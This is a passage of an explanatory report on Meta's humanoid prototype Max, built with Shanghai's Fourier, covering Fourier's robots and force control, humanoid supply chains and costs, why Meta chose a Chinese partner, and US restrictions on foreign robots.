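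Wang still held this view when Meta bought the company. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push* summarizes a post in which he described the goal as "physical AGI", artificial general intelligence for the real world, and argued that robots should learn from human experience as well as from teleoperation. Teleoperation produces very accurate data because it records the robot's own joints, but every hour of data requires a working robot and an hour of an operator's time. Meta sells camera glasses, so it has an obvious interest in training robots on recordings of people instead. This would let it use one of its few advantages over Tesla and Figure, provided that wearers agree to share their recordings and that the missing sense of touch matters less than Brooks thinks.

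The ARI team joined Superintelligence Labs, where it works with the Robotics Studio. Meta placed its new robot researchers with the people who build Muse's models rather than in the hardware division, which suggests that it wants to develop robot control together with its main AI. Work on Max apparently began about a month after the purchase. By then Meta had researchers who could make good use of a prototype, though there is no evidence that their software ran on Max.

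### What a body would add to Muse

Muse launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, for adults only. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and shop. Meta's *Introducing Muse* gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse can turn a saved recipe video into a grocery list, suggest a menu and remember the guests' dietary restrictions. It keeps working after the person closes the app.

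*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that would help with "health, career, finances, home management, hobbies, and more". Muse has no body, so it can help manage a home by booking a plumber or paying the electricity bill, but it can't unpack the groceries. A humanoid could do that, and it could also look into the fridge before writing the shopping list. Seeing the home might be nearly as useful to Muse as handling things in it, although camera glasses, which Meta says will be the next device to get Muse, can provide some of that view at far lower cost.

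In the same essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote, "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence." A robot for chores fits a little awkwardly with that claim, because a machine that folds laundry is plainly automation. But Zuckerberg also wants agents to free up people's time, and housework takes up a good deal of it.

Connecting Muse to a robot would take more than installing it, because Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's data centers, and the functions Meta advertises all involve using a browser and other software. Meta has not published a design. If it divides the work as NVIDIA describes for humanoids, Muse would plan the task, and faster models on the robot, perhaps based on ARI's work on whole-body control, would carry out each step.

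Meta would also need to rethink Muse's safety system for a robot. A second agent, called Sentinel, checks everything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. This works because each of these is a single action that can wait. Carrying a pan of hot water across a kitchen takes thousands of small movements, and a robot can't ask permission for each one or always stop safely halfway. Asking once, before it picks up the pan, would leave most of the danger unaddressed. Mistakes such as scalding a child are also harder to undo than Muse's purchases, which come with a return guarantee on eligible items.

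### Selling robots or licensing software

Max fits either plan, since Meta would need a prototype whether it wanted to sell robots or write specifications for other manufacturers.

The design somewhat suggests that Meta is working toward a product. Engineers who only wanted to test software for grasping and walking would have little use for a face that shows expressions or the projector planned for Max 2, but these features matter to someone living with the robot. Meta's decision to send a product executive to Shanghai is further evidence of this, as are the accounts of unnamed sources who described a consumer robot as the final goal. The Information also presented the project as part of an effort to develop robots for people's homes. But a platform for household robots would also have to handle conversation and eye contact, and Meta might want to test those functions before offering them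 to others.

In May 2026 Quartz still described the licensing plan as central to Meta's robotics effort, with the company opening its tools to the wider industry. But Meta's record with headsets is discouraging. In 2024 it announced that Asus and Lenovo would build headsets on its Horizon operating system, and in late 2025 it paused the program to concentrate on its own hardware. Licensing appeals to manufacturers once a platform has plenty of users, so Meta may have to sell the first robots itself.

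Meta could also do something in between, as it does with smart glasses. It develops the Ray-Ban Meta glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, and they run Meta's software. For a household robot, Meta could similarly handle the AI and much of the design while a company like Fourier builds the body. This is the arrangement closest to how the two companies reportedly made Max.

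## Who is Fourier, and what had it built before Max?

Fourier is a private Shanghai company that spent its first years making machines to help hospital patients move again. It started work on humanoids in 2019 and had released four models by the time it reportedly began building Max with Meta. It has plenty of experience with robots that touch people, but no published test shows that this experience makes its humanoids safer in a home.

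### From rehabilitation to humanoids

Gu Jie, known in English as Alex Gu, founded Fourier in 2015 in Zhangjiang, a technology district of Shanghai. He had studied mechanical engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The encyclopedia entry *Fourier (company)* adds that he had been a sales executive at National Instruments, an American maker of test equipment, and names Zen Koh as a second founder.

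Fourier's early products included an exercise bike, a robotic glove and computer-guided devices for retraining arms and legs. In 2017 the company released the X1, an exoskeleton, or powered frame, that patients wear on their legs. Fourier describes it as the first of its type for commercial use in mainland China.

The South China Morning Post (2023) reported that Gu had long dreamed of building a humanoid and started work on one in 2019, after hundreds of hospitals and care centers in more than ten countries had Fourier's devices. The rehabilitation business has kept growing since. WIPO's *Fourier*, a promotional case study by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, puts its reach at more than 2,000 hospitals and institutions in 40 countries and areas. The Pudong government's *First domestic demonstration base for embodied intelligence rehabilitation lands in Pudong* (2025) gives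 a figure of more than 60 countries and regions. Whichever country count is right, these totals mostly reflect a decade of selling medical devices, not humanoids.

Fourier is named after the French mathematician Joseph Fourier, but it writes the name 傅利叶 in Chinese, whereas the mathematician's is usually written 傅里叶. Its registered name has long been 上海傅利叶智能科技有限公司, in which 智能 means "intelligent", and its English name used to be Fourier Intelligence. The company's timeline dates the shorter English name to 2023, but The Robot Report's *Fourier Intelligence rebrands to Fourier and Fourier Rehab* (2024) covered the change as news in July 2024. The report is probably more reliable because it was written at the time.

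### The humanoids

An early Fourier prototype stood and walked without a tether in 2022, according to *Why Meta Turned to China's Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot* (Lucia, 2026), a TechNode article. Fourier unveiled GR-1 in July 2023. *China's Fourier Intelligence Debuts General-Purpose Humanoid Robot at World AI Conference* (Xu, 2023) reported that the company already listed household service among the robot's possible uses, along with industry, rehabilitation and research. Fourier launched a production version that December, according to *Fourier Intelligence launches production version of GR-1 humanoid robot* (Oitzman, 2023).

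GR-1's joints use a module that Fourier designed. It combines a motor, its drive electronics, a gear that trades speed for turning force, and an encoder that measures the joint's angle. Engineers can put such modules into a body of different proportions without redesigning every joint, which probably helps explain how Max could be ready in three months.

GR-2, from September 2024, is ten centimeters taller and has much stronger joints. Peak torque, or turning force, rose from 230 newton-meters to 436, although Fourier's GR-2 brochure, *New Milestone of Humanoid Robotics*, also gives the figure as "exceeding 380." The optional hands have 12 degrees of freedom each and six touch sensors, which let the robot adjust its grip while holding an object. Fourier also put two encoders in each joint for more accurate control.

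The N1, released in April 2025, is a smaller robot for developers. Paul reports in *This humanoid robot can cartwheel surprisingly well* that Fourier has put the robot's software, blueprints, control settings and parts lists online. The N1 can run and climb stairs 20 centimeters high, which makes it good for studying walking. It is poorly suited to studying tasks such as washing dishes because it comes without hands, and each arm has five degrees of freedom, one fewer than an arm needs to put a hand at any angle within reach.

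Fourier moved toward robots for companionship and care with GR-3 in August 2025. The robot has a soft covering, two screens for eyes, touch sensors, and microphones that can detect where a voice is coming from. Fourier's *About GR-3* places it in "public service spaces", and the company didn't begin to show it as a household robot until 2026.

| Robot | First shown | Height | Weight | Degrees of freedom | Purpose |
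|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | July 2023 | 1.65 m | 55 kg | 44 (up to 54 in the Chinese brochure) | Research, reception, exhibitions, security patrols, rehabilitation |
| GR-2 | September 2024 | 1.75 m | 63 kg | Up to 53 | Research, reception, manufacturing, rehabilitation and nursing |
| N1 | April 2025 | 1.3 m | 38 kg | 23 | Open-source machine for developers |
| GR-3 | August 2025 | 1.65 m | 71 kg | Up to 55 | Companionship and interaction in public places |
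| Max | August 2026, inside Meta | 1.5 m | 48 kg | Undisclosed | Research toward a household robot |

The measurements of the four older robots come from Fourier and are not perfectly consistent. Fourier lists the N1 at 1.3 meters and 38 kilograms in one place, and at 1.245 meters and about 39 kilograms in another. Fourier's data sheet *傅利叶通用人形机器人GR-1技术参数* lists several versions of the GR-1 that weigh 55 to 60 kilograms.

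The number of degrees of freedom depends heavily on the hands. GR-3 has 31 in its head, waist, arms and legs. The standard hands add 12, making 43, and only the optional hands bring the total to the advertised 55. Fourier's figure of 54 for GR-1 counts 11 in each hand. The figure of 44 matches the same body with six in each hand, so the higher figure may include finger joints that share a motor.

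Max is between N1 and GR-1 in size, 57 percent of the way from N1 to GR-1 in height and 59 percent in weight. That would fit a new body made from parts Fourier already had in this size range, but it doesn't show which model the engineers started from. They can't simply have shortened GR-3, which is only 15 centimeters taller than Max but 23 kilograms heavier.

The load that Fourier's robots can carry in one hand has hardly changed from GR-1 to GR-3. It is about three kilograms, less than the weight of a pot with four liters of water. Battery life has improved from about two hours in GR-2 to three in GR-3. GR-3's batteries hold 936 watt-hours, so three hours implies an average draw of 312 watts, a third of the robot's rated power. Adding a Jetson Thor like Max's, running at its limit of 130 watts, would cut battery life to a little over two hours.

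In July 2026, while work on Max was reportedly under way, Fourier showed several new machines in Shanghai. The smallest, GR Nano, is a companion for a desk or bedside table, with large eyes that react when someone touches it. It is supposed to develop a personality to suit its owner over time. It can't carry things, as 快科技 pointed out in *桌面猫猫头机器人GR Nano亮相* (2026), so it has little in common with Max beyond an expressive face. The photograph accompanying Liu and Tao's article about Max shows a GR Nano, not Max. GR Mini is also small but walks on two legs, and Fourier intends it for exhibition halls, performances and homes for the elderly.

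Fourier addressed the weak arms by building a robot without legs. The GRW has two arms on a wheeled base and can handle up to 16 kilograms, according to 金融界's *直击WAIC2026｜傅利叶“猫猫头”机器人家族等多款新品亮相，诠释“机器人如何服务于人* (2026). But *Wheeled Dual-arm Robot Adapts to Diverse Tasks* (Du and Li, 2026) puts its weight at about 160 kilograms, more than three times that of Max. Fourier is aiming it at warehouses, factories and care facilities.

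### How force control works

An ordinary factory robot follows position commands. If the program calls for an elbow angle of 90 degrees, the motor pushes until the elbow gets there, even if someone's arm is in the way. A robot with force control also regulates how hard it pushes.

The robot first has to detect the contact. Touch sensors can do this directly. Where there are none, the controller can work it out from the motors, by calculating how much torque a joint should need for its current movement and comparing that with the torque it is actually producing. Suppose the elbow should need 5 newton-meters and is producing 8. Something is resisting with the other 3, and if the contact is at the hand, 0.3 meters from the elbow, the force there is

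3 N·m / 0.3 m = 10 N

or about the weight of a liter of water.

The controller also limits the torque. Fourier lists an upper limit of 42.9 newton-meters for GR-3's elbow, which at the same distance allows a push of 143 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms. That is a lot of force on a child's hand, so the software needs a lower limit near people. A limit of 6 newton-meters would reduce the push to 20 newtons. But holding GR-3's full load of three kilograms with the forearm level takes almost 9 newton-meters, before counting the weight of the arm. The software can allow for the load and limit only the extra torque, but this requires information about what the robot is carrying.

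Finally, the joint has to give way when someone pushes it. A common method makes the motor imitate a spring with some friction. Apart from the torque that holds up the arm, the motor produces

*τ* = *k*(*θ*₀ − *θ*) − *bω*

where *θ*₀ is the angle the joint should have, *θ* is the angle it has, *ω* is its speed, *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and *b* is the friction. With *k* at 20 newton-meters per radian, a push of 10 newtons at the hand turns the elbow by 3/20 = 0.15 radians, so the hand moves back about 4.5 centimeters. With *k* at 2,000, it moves less than half a millimeter, and the arm feels like a railing. Softness has a price, because a soft arm is also easily pushed off course when it is trying to put a plate in a rack. Engineers therefore change the stiffness to suit the task.

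### Does experience with patients carry over to homes?

Lucia credits the rehabilitation business with giving Fourier years of experience in force feedback and motion control, and calls it a relevant starting point for Max. After a stroke, a patient's muscles can tighten without warning, and an exoskeleton that forced the leg through its planned movement could injure the patient. The exoskeleton should also help only as much as the patient needs, or the patient will stop trying. Engineers who build one therefore have to work out how to sense and limit force. A household robot must do the same when someone takes a cup from its hand or leans on its arm.

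But an exoskeleton's task is easier in some ways. It touches the patient at known places, usually with a therapist watching. People can bump into any part of a humanoid, and its legs can't simply go soft when pushed because it has to stay standing. GR-3's emergency stop immediately cuts power to the joints, which would keep a hand from squeezing but could also make the robot fall. A falling GR-3 would release up to 575 joules, by the same calculation that gave about 350 for Max.

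No published test settles the matter. A useful one would measure how hard a Fourier humanoid presses on a person when it hits or traps them, ideally alongside a similar robot from a company with no medical background. According to its brochure, GR-1 keeps its balance when something knocks it, but a robot could do this well and still hurt the person who bumped into it.

The closest thing to evidence from a home is a demonstration called "Embodied Home", which Fourier staged in a mock apartment in July 2026 and again in August. Several GR-3 robots divided up the work of receiving guests, delivering items and keeping watch. 金融界 reported that they could also respond to a vague remark such as "I'm thirsty". *Fourier Showcases 'Tech + Ecosystem' at WRC 2026* (Li, 2026) reported that visitors gave the robots instructions in ordinary language. This is somewhat better evidence than a film, because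 the company couldn't choose the best take. But neither account gives a success rate or a measurement of force, and a company sets up its own booth to suit its robots.

Better evidence may come from hospitals. In May 2025 Fourier and the Shanghai International Medical Center announced a joint base for testing robots in rehabilitation, and they plan to develop standards for that use. Even good results would apply mainly to supervised patients and only loosely to home use.

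### Building bodies for other companies' AI

Fourier advertises its humanoids as "Made for AI", meaning that a laboratory or company with its own AI models can buy a Fourier body to run them on. In 2024 NVIDIA named Fourier among the developers working with Project GR00T, its program for humanoid AI models, and researchers later used a GR-1 to demonstrate household tasks. Fourier's engineers also use NVIDIA's tools. *Spotlight*, which NVIDIA wrote with Fourier's research team, describes training the robots in Isaac Gym, a simulator where they can practice movements without risk to the hardware.

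The division of work is clearest in a July 2026 partnership with GigaAI, which develops world models. Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026) reported that Fourier would supply the robots, core components and software tools for deployment, while GigaAI would supply the "brain", including vision-language-action models. In the headline of NetEase's *独家｜对话傅利叶顾捷* (2026), an interview published on the Chinese portal on November 18, Gu promises that Fourier will keep to its boundary and not build the brain.

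The boundary is less clear than that suggests. The robots in the mock apartment used Fourier's own system for mapping rooms and the objects in them, and most people would say a robot that hears "I'm thirsty" and plans a trip to fetch a drink is doing brain work. Perhaps Gu means that Fourier won't develop large general models to compete with its customers'. That would be sensible, because an AI company has reason to be wary of a supplier that might become a rival.

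Fourier also releases some of its work for free to attract developers. In March 2025 it released ActionNet, a dataset of about 30,000 recordings of its teleoperated robots doing manual tasks. The free data makes Fourier's robot hands more attractive to AI developers, who would otherwise have to record their own. A month later it released the open-source N1. Cai Yusheng, a research director at Fourier, said that the earlier robots had been for business customers and that the company now wanted to lower the technical barriers for others (Qiao, 2025, *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Unveils First Open-Source Android*). However, according to WIPO, Fourier keeps its core hardware and industrial designs protected, and it has registered GR-2's appearance in markets including Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

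### Funding and the plan to go public

The venture investor IDG Capital backed Fourier early. In 2022 SoftBank's second Vision Fund led a round of 400 million yuan, joined by Prosperity7, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco. In January 2025 the company raised nearly 800 million yuan, about $110 million at the time, from investors that included funds tied to the Shanghai government. The Wire China's *Gu Jie 顾捷* cites an older valuation of $300 million to $500 million. There is no reliable public figure for 2026.

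A person close to Fourier told 凤凰网 for its November 2 article that the company was under considerable financial pressure and had laid off some of its research staff. The source is anonymous, and Fourier hasn't published accounts that would confirm or refute the claim. But it is consistent with reports from several people in the industry that investors had recently stopped funding robotics companies that lacked a major technical breakthrough.

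Many of Fourier's backers have been waiting for years to sell their shares, and a stock market listing would let them. By early November the company had converted into a joint-stock company, a requirement for listing in mainland China. It had not filed a prospectus or registered for the supervised preparation that comes before one. Several competitors are further along. Unitree and UBTech have already listed, and in May 2026 the exchanges accepted applications from Deep Robotics and Leju, which each hope to raise about 2.5 billion yuan, roughly three times Fourier's entire 2025 round.

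A famous customer would help a company in this position, which makes it more believable that Fourier covered some of the cost of Meta's samples, as 凤凰网's industry sources said. Fourier's position also makes Max's successors less certain, because the company couldn't keep building them if it ran out of money.

### Orders and deliveries

Omdia, a market research firm, ranked Fourier sixth in the world for humanoid shipments in 2025, according to Lucia. This is the best available evidence that Fourier delivers robots in some quantity, because it is based on shipments rather than announced orders, which may be filled late or never. But the ranking doesn't include the number of robots shipped, and the leaders in this young industry may ship many times as many as Fourier.

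Fourier's own descriptions are less useful. It calls GR-1 the first mass-produced humanoid, but this is a claim about how it makes the robot and doesn't show how many it has sold. Fourier's *About GR-2* calls that robot's uses in reception, research, manufacturing and rehabilitation "experimental applications", so at least some of the machines it has delivered were in trial use.

Meta's robots are a few samples rather than a commercial order, and Meta has not announced any purchase of finished robots from Fourier. If Fourier applies to go public, its prospectus will have to include audited revenue and describe its main customers. It might also show how much of its income comes from humanoids and how much still comes from hospitals.

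## Why did Meta go to Shanghai for the hardware?

Meta has given one reason, that some robot parts are hard to buy in the United States, and industry data support it. This helps explain why Meta looked to China, but not why it chose Fourier. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The most likely explanation is that Fourier already had a suitable robot body and was willing to alter it for a customer who wanted only a few, but neither company has said so.

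### What Meta said and did

In its headline, 凤凰网 overstated the Meta spokesperson's remark as a claim that buying parts in the United States is "too difficult". Meta didn't say which parts it meant. It also had an interest in presenting its use of a Chinese supplier as a necessity that its competitors share, because that could deflect criticism.

The remark also concerns only parts. A company can order motors from China and assemble the robot in California. Tesla designs the actuators, or powered joints, of its Optimus humanoid itself and still relies on Chinese suppliers. Meta must have had another reason to let a Chinese company build the whole robot.

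Miller's reported stay of nearly two months at Fourier's factory suggests that Meta wanted a say in the robot's design, since a vice president would hardly need to stay so long just to buy finished robots. Liu and Tao reported that other members of the robotics team also traveled to China. Someone on site can pick up a new part and ask for a change that afternoon, without waiting for an answer from California. In summer, Shanghai is 15 hours ahead, so a question that an engineer sends from the factory at 9 a.m. arrives at 6 p.m. the previous day, when many people in California have gone home.

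The reported changes to the hardware support this. According to 凤凰网, the engineers changed the proportions, head, display and cameras of Fourier's earlier humanoids and added mechanical hands and a shoe-like structure for the feet. If Meta had only wanted to test software, it could have bought a standard humanoid. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* that many American researchers do this with robots from Unitree, a Chinese competitor of Fourier.

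After showing Max to employees, Meta advertised for a supplier engineer in Shanghai and for a product designer and technical project managers in Shenzhen. The design job runs from early design and testing through to mass production. These advertisements came too late to show why Meta first went to Fourier, but they suggest that it found it useful to have hardware staff in China. Shenzhen is about 1,200 kilometers from Fourier's factory, and a company that planned to leave all the purchasing to Fourier would have little need for its own supplier engineer. Meta may want direct relationships with the companies that make the parts.

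### Where humanoids come from

Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoid robots, although estimates vary. For 2025, Ngo (2026) cites Omdia's figures in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, and Chelsea Sun (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's in *Nine out of Every Ten Humanoid Robots Worldwide*. For the first half of 2026, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate by Smart Analytics Global, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher one.

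| Estimate by | Period | Humanoids shipped worldwide | Chinese companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | About 13,000 | Most |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 13,000–16,000 | About 90% |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | At least 86% |

The last figure is a minimum because it covers only the five largest companies, all Chinese, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Xinhua gives China a lower share, eight robots in ten, but puts Chinese annual shipments at 14,400, more than Omdia's total for the whole world in 2025. The firms probably define "humanoid" differently, for example in whether they include robots on wheels.

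Much of this lead comes from sales within China. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers bought more than 85 percent of the robots. That leaves about 15 percent for everyone else, while companies outside China made about 3 percent. Even if those companies sold every one of their robots outside China, Chinese makers still supplied roughly

(15 − 3) / 15 = 80%

of the foreign market. An American company looking for a humanoid in 2026 would therefore have found mostly Chinese ones on offer. Shipment figures can miss robots that a company builds for its own use, however, so they may understate what American companies are able to make.

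### Where the parts come from

Actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to the consulting firm McKinsey's article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. An electric motor turns fast but with little force, so most joints need a compact gearbox, or reducer. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that spins at 3,000 revolutions per minute and produces 1 newton-meter turns the joint at 30 revolutions per minute with 100 newton-meters, before friction losses. Some joints instead use a roller screw, which converts the motor's rotation into a straight push.

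The supply of these parts is uneven. McKinsey's article covers most of them, but the figure for bearings and encoders comes from RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), which summarizes McKinsey's research.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | Make a motor strong for its size | China has about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining |
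| Motors | Drive the joints | Many manufacturers, which already supply electric cars and factories |
| Precision bearings and encoders | Let a joint turn smoothly and measure its angle | China makes about 40% of those used in humanoids |
| Strain-wave reducers | Trade speed for torque | A few companies, including Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and China's Leaderdrive |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | A few specialists, including Sweden's SKF and some Asian companies |
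| Six-axis force sensors | Measure pushes and twists, for example at the wrist | A few specialists, including the American company ATI |

China clearly dominates magnets. Reducers and roller screws are hard to source mainly because few companies anywhere can make them precisely enough, and some of the leading ones are Japanese or European. Motors are plentiful worldwide, but Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) lists them with screws, reducers and batteries among the parts that have few suppliers based in the United States. It concludes that nearly every robot developer needs critical parts from China or elsewhere in Asia, which is much the same point Meta made more than a year later. Meta's remark is therefore believable, but it would also be true of a company that bought its reducers in Japan.

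China's advantage comes largely from electric cars, which use many of the same motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics as robots. Car factories buy so many of these parts that suppliers have already paid for the machinery and learned to make them cheaply. Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner, told O'Brien that the government also offers incentives for making components and for using robots.

### How much Chinese parts save

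A widely repeated estimate puts the parts for one humanoid at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. RoboHorizon applies these figures to Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and says that McKinsey cited them from another analysis. An investment newsletter, Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*, attributes nearly identical figures for 2025 to Morgan Stanley. These are almost certainly the same estimate, so the two accounts don't confirm each other. The ratio is

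$131,000 / $46,000 ≈ 2.8

so avoiding Chinese suppliers nearly triples the bill and adds $85,000 per robot.

The estimate covers only parts, not assembly, software or engineers' salaries. It compares a robot that uses the Chinese supply chain with one that avoids it, but a company could also buy just its magnets and motors in China. Prices depend heavily on how many parts a company orders, and they will have changed since 2025. The estimate is also for Optimus, which has different motors and hands from Max.

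Other figures show how much the choice of robot matters. McKinsey puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. The newer Optimus V3 costs more than $60,000 to make, even with suppliers in China, according to Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market*, and its elaborate hands account for nearly a fifth of the parts bill. Unitree is at the other extreme. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives its average selling price as about $25,000 and its gross margin as roughly 60 percent, which implies a production cost of

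$25,000 × (1 − 0.6) = $10,000

per robot. Unitree mostly sells a small model, the G1, so this doesn't mean that it could build an Optimus for $10,000.

The saving would have mattered little for Max itself. If Meta had saved the full $85,000 on each of ten prototypes, the total would have been $850,000. Reality Labs, the division that set up the robotics group, was losing that much about every 23 minutes at the end of 2024. For 100,000 household robots, the same saving per robot would total $8.5 billion. Lower cost is therefore a much better reason to learn how to manufacture in China before launching a product than to build a few research machines there.

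Chen Jing, the expert Liu and Tao interviewed, said that Fourier's products cost much less than American ones, but gave no prices. Unitree's figures show that other Chinese companies build cheaply too, so low cost doesn't explain why Meta chose Fourier in particular.

### Speed and nearby suppliers

Speed is a better explanation for a prototype. BigGo ファイナンス describes Fourier as one of the Chinese startups that have attracted attention for making robot bodies and parts faster and more cheaply than many Western companies. The reported three-month timeline fits that description, although Fourier's existing designs probably saved more time than its location did.

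Nearby suppliers help because engineers rarely get a part right the first time. If each attempt takes a week to design and test, a week to make, and a day to deliver, engineers can fit six attempts into 13 weeks. If shipping and customs add another week, they can fit four. These durations are made up, but the effect is real, and it is largest when engineers are changing many parts at once, as they reportedly did with Max.

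The suppliers of Max's parts and their locations are not public. Even if most of the parts came from around Shanghai, this would favor any robot maker in the city. AgiBot, for example, is also based there and shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than any other company in the world, according to Counterpoint Research. If Meta had only wanted a fast manufacturer close to its suppliers, AgiBot would have been an obvious choice.

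### Why Fourier?

Two of the proposed explanations fit Fourier better than most of its competitors. One, suggested by an outside commentator, is its experience with safe contact from years of making rehabilitation machines. That experience would be useful in a partner for a household robot, and few humanoid makers have a similar background. The theory is plausible, but Meta hasn't mentioned it, and nothing in the reported hardware changes suggests that it influenced the choice.

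The other possible reason is that Fourier was willing to build to a customer's design. The evidence for this is stronger. Even the industry sources who denied that there was a joint development program said that Fourier does this kind of work, and the list of changes to the head, cameras and body also suggests it.

The larger companies had less reason to take such a job. Unitree sells thousands of its own robots at a 60 percent margin, so it would give up profitable work by assigning engineers to a few custom machines. AgiBot is developing its own AI model for robots, GO-3, which makes it a potential competitor to Meta. Fourier's chief executive, by contrast, has promised not to build the "brain".

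Fourier also had more to gain. The five companies ahead of it in Omdia's 2025 ranking were all Chinese too, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Fourier isn't in Counterpoint Research's top five for early 2026, so if Counterpoint counted its robots in the same way, it shipped no more than the 650 that fifth-placed Leju shipped in the half-year. For a company of this size that is trying to attract investors, Meta's name could be worth far more than the payment for a few samples.

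Even so, Leju or another small manufacturer might have accepted the same terms. Chen argued that engineering readiness and low cost would explain why Meta chose Fourier over American companies, but this doesn't explain why it chose Fourier over other Chinese ones. Personal contacts or a quick reply to an email could have decided the choice.

### The talks with Unitree and Figure

Meta had considered other partners. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Meta was in early discussions with Unitree and with Figure AI, a humanoid robot company in California. Some later accounts made the talks sound more advanced. For example, mashdigi ran the headline *Meta's Reality Labs appears to be collaborating with China's Yushu Technology* (Unitree's Chinese name), although the article itself says the talks were at an early stage.

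No deal with either company has become public. The talks may have failed, lapsed when Meta's plans changed, or continued in private. Figure had its own AI and little need for Meta's. Unitree had less of a conflict, and its later work with NVIDIA shows it was willing to put an American company's technology in its robots.

The talks also concerned a different arrangement. Meta planned to license its technology, whereas Fourier reportedly built a robot to Meta's requirements. Failing to agree on a license would not have ruled out a deal to build a robot. But the talks show that Meta was speaking to an American company as well as a Chinese one, so it had not settled on China from the start.

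An American manufacturer could in principle have built Max. Jabil, a contract manufacturer based in Florida, produces the Apollo humanoid for the Texas company Apptronik, but Apptronik brought its own design. Meta apparently needed a partner that already had a working humanoid and would let outsiders change it. The American companies with good humanoids mostly want to sell complete robots with their own AI.

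### NVIDIA's robot with Unitree

NVIDIA publicly made a similar choice. In June 2026, Unitree announced the H2 Plus, the first humanoid reference design built on NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T platform for robot AI. A reference design is a standard machine that others can use as a starting point. Researchers who use the same body can compare results and share software without first adapting it to different arms and cameras.

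In both projects, an American company supplies the AI technology, a Chinese company builds the body, and NVIDIA provides the computing platform. NVIDIA sells computers and software to robot makers in general, so it benefits when many laboratories use the H2 Plus, while Meta changed Fourier's hardware for its own research. This difference may be why Unitree announced its project but Fourier has declined to discuss Max.

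The H2 Plus also shows that Meta's choice was not unusual. NVIDIA has worked with humanoid makers in several countries and still chose a Chinese one for the first reference design. American researchers who buy Unitree's robots, as O'Brien observed, divide the work in the same way on a smaller scale.

### Complementary strengths or a dangerous dependence?

Chen considers this division natural. He told the Global Times that American companies lead in AI, while China has the most complete supply chain for robots, makes most of the motors, reducers and sensors it needs, and can increase production faster. China's automated factories also provide plenty of data for training robots. Chen expects Chinese companies to work with American AI companies as both contract manufacturers and research partners, and calls decoupling the two industries "simply unrealistic".

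The Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which wants foreign companies to keep buying from China, so it had reason to choose this expert and argument. Sources without that interest, including Morgan Stanley and McKinsey, support the part about manufacturing. The argument about factory data has little to do with Max, since recordings from an assembly line won't teach a robot much about tidying a bedroom. The two industries may also not stay complementary. AgiBot's work on AI models suggests that Chinese companies intend to compete with American ones in AI as well.

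Critics see the same facts as a weakness. According to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley*, the bank's analysts believe that China could "dial the output of the Western manufacturing complex" through its control of rare-earth metals, and that building new capacity elsewhere could take up to 20 years. McKinsey notes that changes to China's export licenses have already disrupted the magnet market, and that Elon Musk has said a magnet shortage affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Luna Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts doubted Tesla could reach its target of $20,000 per robot without Chinese suppliers. Jeff Burnstein, the president of an American robotics trade group, is lobbying Washington for a national strategy to develop robots at home.

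The critics are right about the risk, but most of it comes from the parts. An export ban would also have stopped Max if Meta had built it in California with Chinese magnets. A non-Chinese supply chain would reduce the risk, at nearly three times the cost if the $131,000 estimate is right, but some of the magnets might still contain metals refined in China.

Having Fourier build the body adds further risks. Fourier is reportedly short of money. Its engineers know how Max fits together and are learning what Meta wants from a household robot, which could help them if they later build one for somebody else. A contract could limit this, but it is not publicly known who owns Max's design. The US or Chinese government could also end the cooperation. These risks are probably acceptable for a few research prototypes, because Meta could keep its software and what it had learned if it lost Fourier.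 They would be much more serious for a product that Meta had promised to customers. The engineers Meta is hiring in China could help it move to another manufacturer there, but would be less useful if it had to move production out of the country.

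## Do US restrictions on foreign robots stand in Max's way?

US restrictions don't apply to a Max that stays in Shanghai, and Meta can probably bring a few to the United States for research. Selling one there would be much harder, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) closed the US market to new models of foreign-made mobile robots on July 28, 2026, when Meta and Fourier were reportedly still working on the first prototype. If Fourier built a household robot for Meta in China, Meta would need an exemption from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to sell it to Americans.

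Work on Max 2 reportedly began in September, at least a month after the ban. Meta therefore started a second Chinese-built prototype knowing it couldn't freely sell such a robot in the US. This is consistent with its statement that the prototypes are not for sale, but also with a plan to move production later.

### How a telecommunications regulator can ban robots

Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. This requirement used to be mainly for preventing radio interference. Under a 2019 law, the FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it can't authorize new equipment on that list.

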